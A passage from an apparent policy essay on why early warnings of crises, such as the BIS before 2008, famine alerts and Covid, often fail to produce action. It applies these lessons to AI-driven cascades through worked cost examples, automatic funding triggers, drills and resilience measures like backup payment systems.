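In mid-2007 the BIS compared the dangers ahead to those at the start of the Great Depression, according to a newspaper article quoted in Credit Writedowns' *BIS warns of worsening credit crisis and deflation* (2008). American mortgage defaults were already bringing down hedge funds. Lehman Brothers collapsed about 15 months after the warning, which left enough time to prepare for a crisis but not to undo the lending boom.

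The BIS saw stress building before the 2008 financial crisis, but central banks did not act on its warnings. The IMF gave few clear warnings between 2004 and 2007 and largely endorsed American and British financial practices. Its evaluators blamed groupthink, a belief that rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis, and a culture that discouraged dissent. The IMF's chief economist had given one of the clearest warnings, which suggests that a large organisation can have the right information and still fail to report it officially.

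The BIS's record looks better in hindsight than it may deserve, because an institution that warns about credit every year will be right eventually.

### What the precedents leave out

These three cases are a biased sample, like the ecologists' records of collapses, because they are famous for the disasters that followed. Warnings that people heeded are easier to forget. For instance, before the hunger crisis in Africa's Sahel region peaked in 2012, the World Food Programme opened a supply line six months early, using a fund for buying food in advance. The three cases show that good warnings can fail to produce action, but they are no basis for estimating how often that happens.

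Governments may also respond better to some AI cascades than to famine warnings. Bailey points out that the governments most able to prevent a famine are barely accountable to the people at risk, but a minister whose own voters have gone unpaid has to answer to them. The same minister might be slower to act on harm to a marginal group, such as welfare applicants whom an AI system has wrongly flagged, or on a warning that blamed the government.

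### Waiting for proof

As the UN panel warned, governments that wait for proof may act too late, but those that act early may spend money on a danger that isn't real. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* calls this the evidence dilemma. Its example is cyber risk, where researchers know that advanced AI can help with some attacks but can't estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy.

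Whether a government should act now or wait can depend on how much damage would become unavoidable while it waits. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a cascade that would do 100 units of damage, and a measure costing 5 units would prevent all of it if the government acted now. Waiting costs nothing if the danger turns out not to be real. If it is real, the government still pays for the measure and also suffers the damage that has become unavoidable. If that damage is 20 units, waiting costs 2.5 on average (10 percent of 25) and is the better choice. If it is 80 units, waiting costs 8.5 on average and the government should act now.

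The break-even point is 45 units for this measure, but only 9 units for one that costs 1. The speed of the harm matters as much as its probability. If an outbreak doubles every four days, an eight-day delay lets it grow fourfold, and the 41 days between the WHO's emergency declaration and its use of the word "pandemic" would let it grow more than a thousandfold. Job losses that build up over a decade leave far more time to study the data before acting.

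One way around the dilemma is to decide beforehand what to assume. The Covid panel argues that the WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise, because respiratory viruses often spread this way. A similar rule could work for software, with officials assuming that attackers can exploit any serious flaw in a widely used program. But nobody has seen enough AI cascades to write such a rule for a whole cascade.

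### Agreed triggers and drills

Governments can also decide in advance how to respond when an indicator crosses a threshold. Seal and Bailey suggest funds that release money automatically at an agreed warning level, so aid agencies do not have to wait for politicians. Bailey cites the African Risk Capacity initiative, under which governments would receive early funding when rainfall indices pointed to drought. In the payments case, a law could guarantee emergency advances as soon as 5 percent of wages were late at firms that did not use the failed provider.

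Releasing money automatically at a set threshold removes the temptation to wait and see, but it has limits. Rainfall records go back decades, so planners can check how often a given threshold would have released money needlessly. Nobody can do this yet for AI. A trigger also releases only money, so in Somalia it would not have secured access to al-Shabaab's territory or protection from prosecution.

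The action should also do little harm if a government takes it by mistake. If a false alarm leads the government to release wage advances, the state pays some administrative costs and absorbs a few bad debts. If a false alarm leads it to shut down a widely used AI model, hospitals and banks that depend on the model could stop working, and the shutdown would then cause a cascade itself.

Drills address a different weakness, that people may not know how to carry out the plan. The Covid panel wants routine exercises, after which governments would immediately fix whatever went wrong. A drill for the payments attack could test whether anyone at the finance ministry answers the phone on a Saturday, whether banks may lawfully send their wage data, and whether anyone still knows how to settle payments by hand. It would cost little and would be useful even without the observatory. However, the evidence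 for drills is indirect. The countries that responded well to Covid had lived through a real epidemic, and people learn less from an exercise.

### Resilience that needs no forecast

If warnings so often fail to produce action, governments might do more good by spending the money on resilience, as *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* recommends. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience a core part of a competitive national AI strategy, which may appeal to governments that would not slow AI down for safety.

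A backup payment system works whether a criminal, a faulty update or a flood has stopped the main one. It needs no secret test results and no proof that AI was responsible, so the case for it doesn't depend on most of the five premises. If a successful observatory would halve the damage from a cascade, and has the 33 percent chance of success calculated earlier, it would prevent about 16 percent of the damage on average. A backup system that cost the same and reliably prevented 20 percent would be a better use of the money.

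But resilience is hard to maintain when nothing is going wrong. Governments built up medical stockpiles after the 2009 flu pandemic but had let them run down by 2020. When Covid arrived, every country needed masks at once, many of the suppliers were in a few countries, and by April 2020, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical goods. Spare capacity also doesn't help with every risk, and it can make some worse. Extra payment systems wouldn't stop a government from slowly taking control of the courts, and having several independent data centres would make a police state harder to remove.

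No country can afford a spare of everything, so someone also has to decide what to reinforce, and monitoring can inform that choice. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts both AI monitoring and incident response under "societal resilience". The World Food Programme's early purchases in the Sahel worked because it knew from warnings where to send the food. For AI, an observatory's most dependable product might be a yearly map of shared suppliers, which would show where a second supplier was worth paying for.
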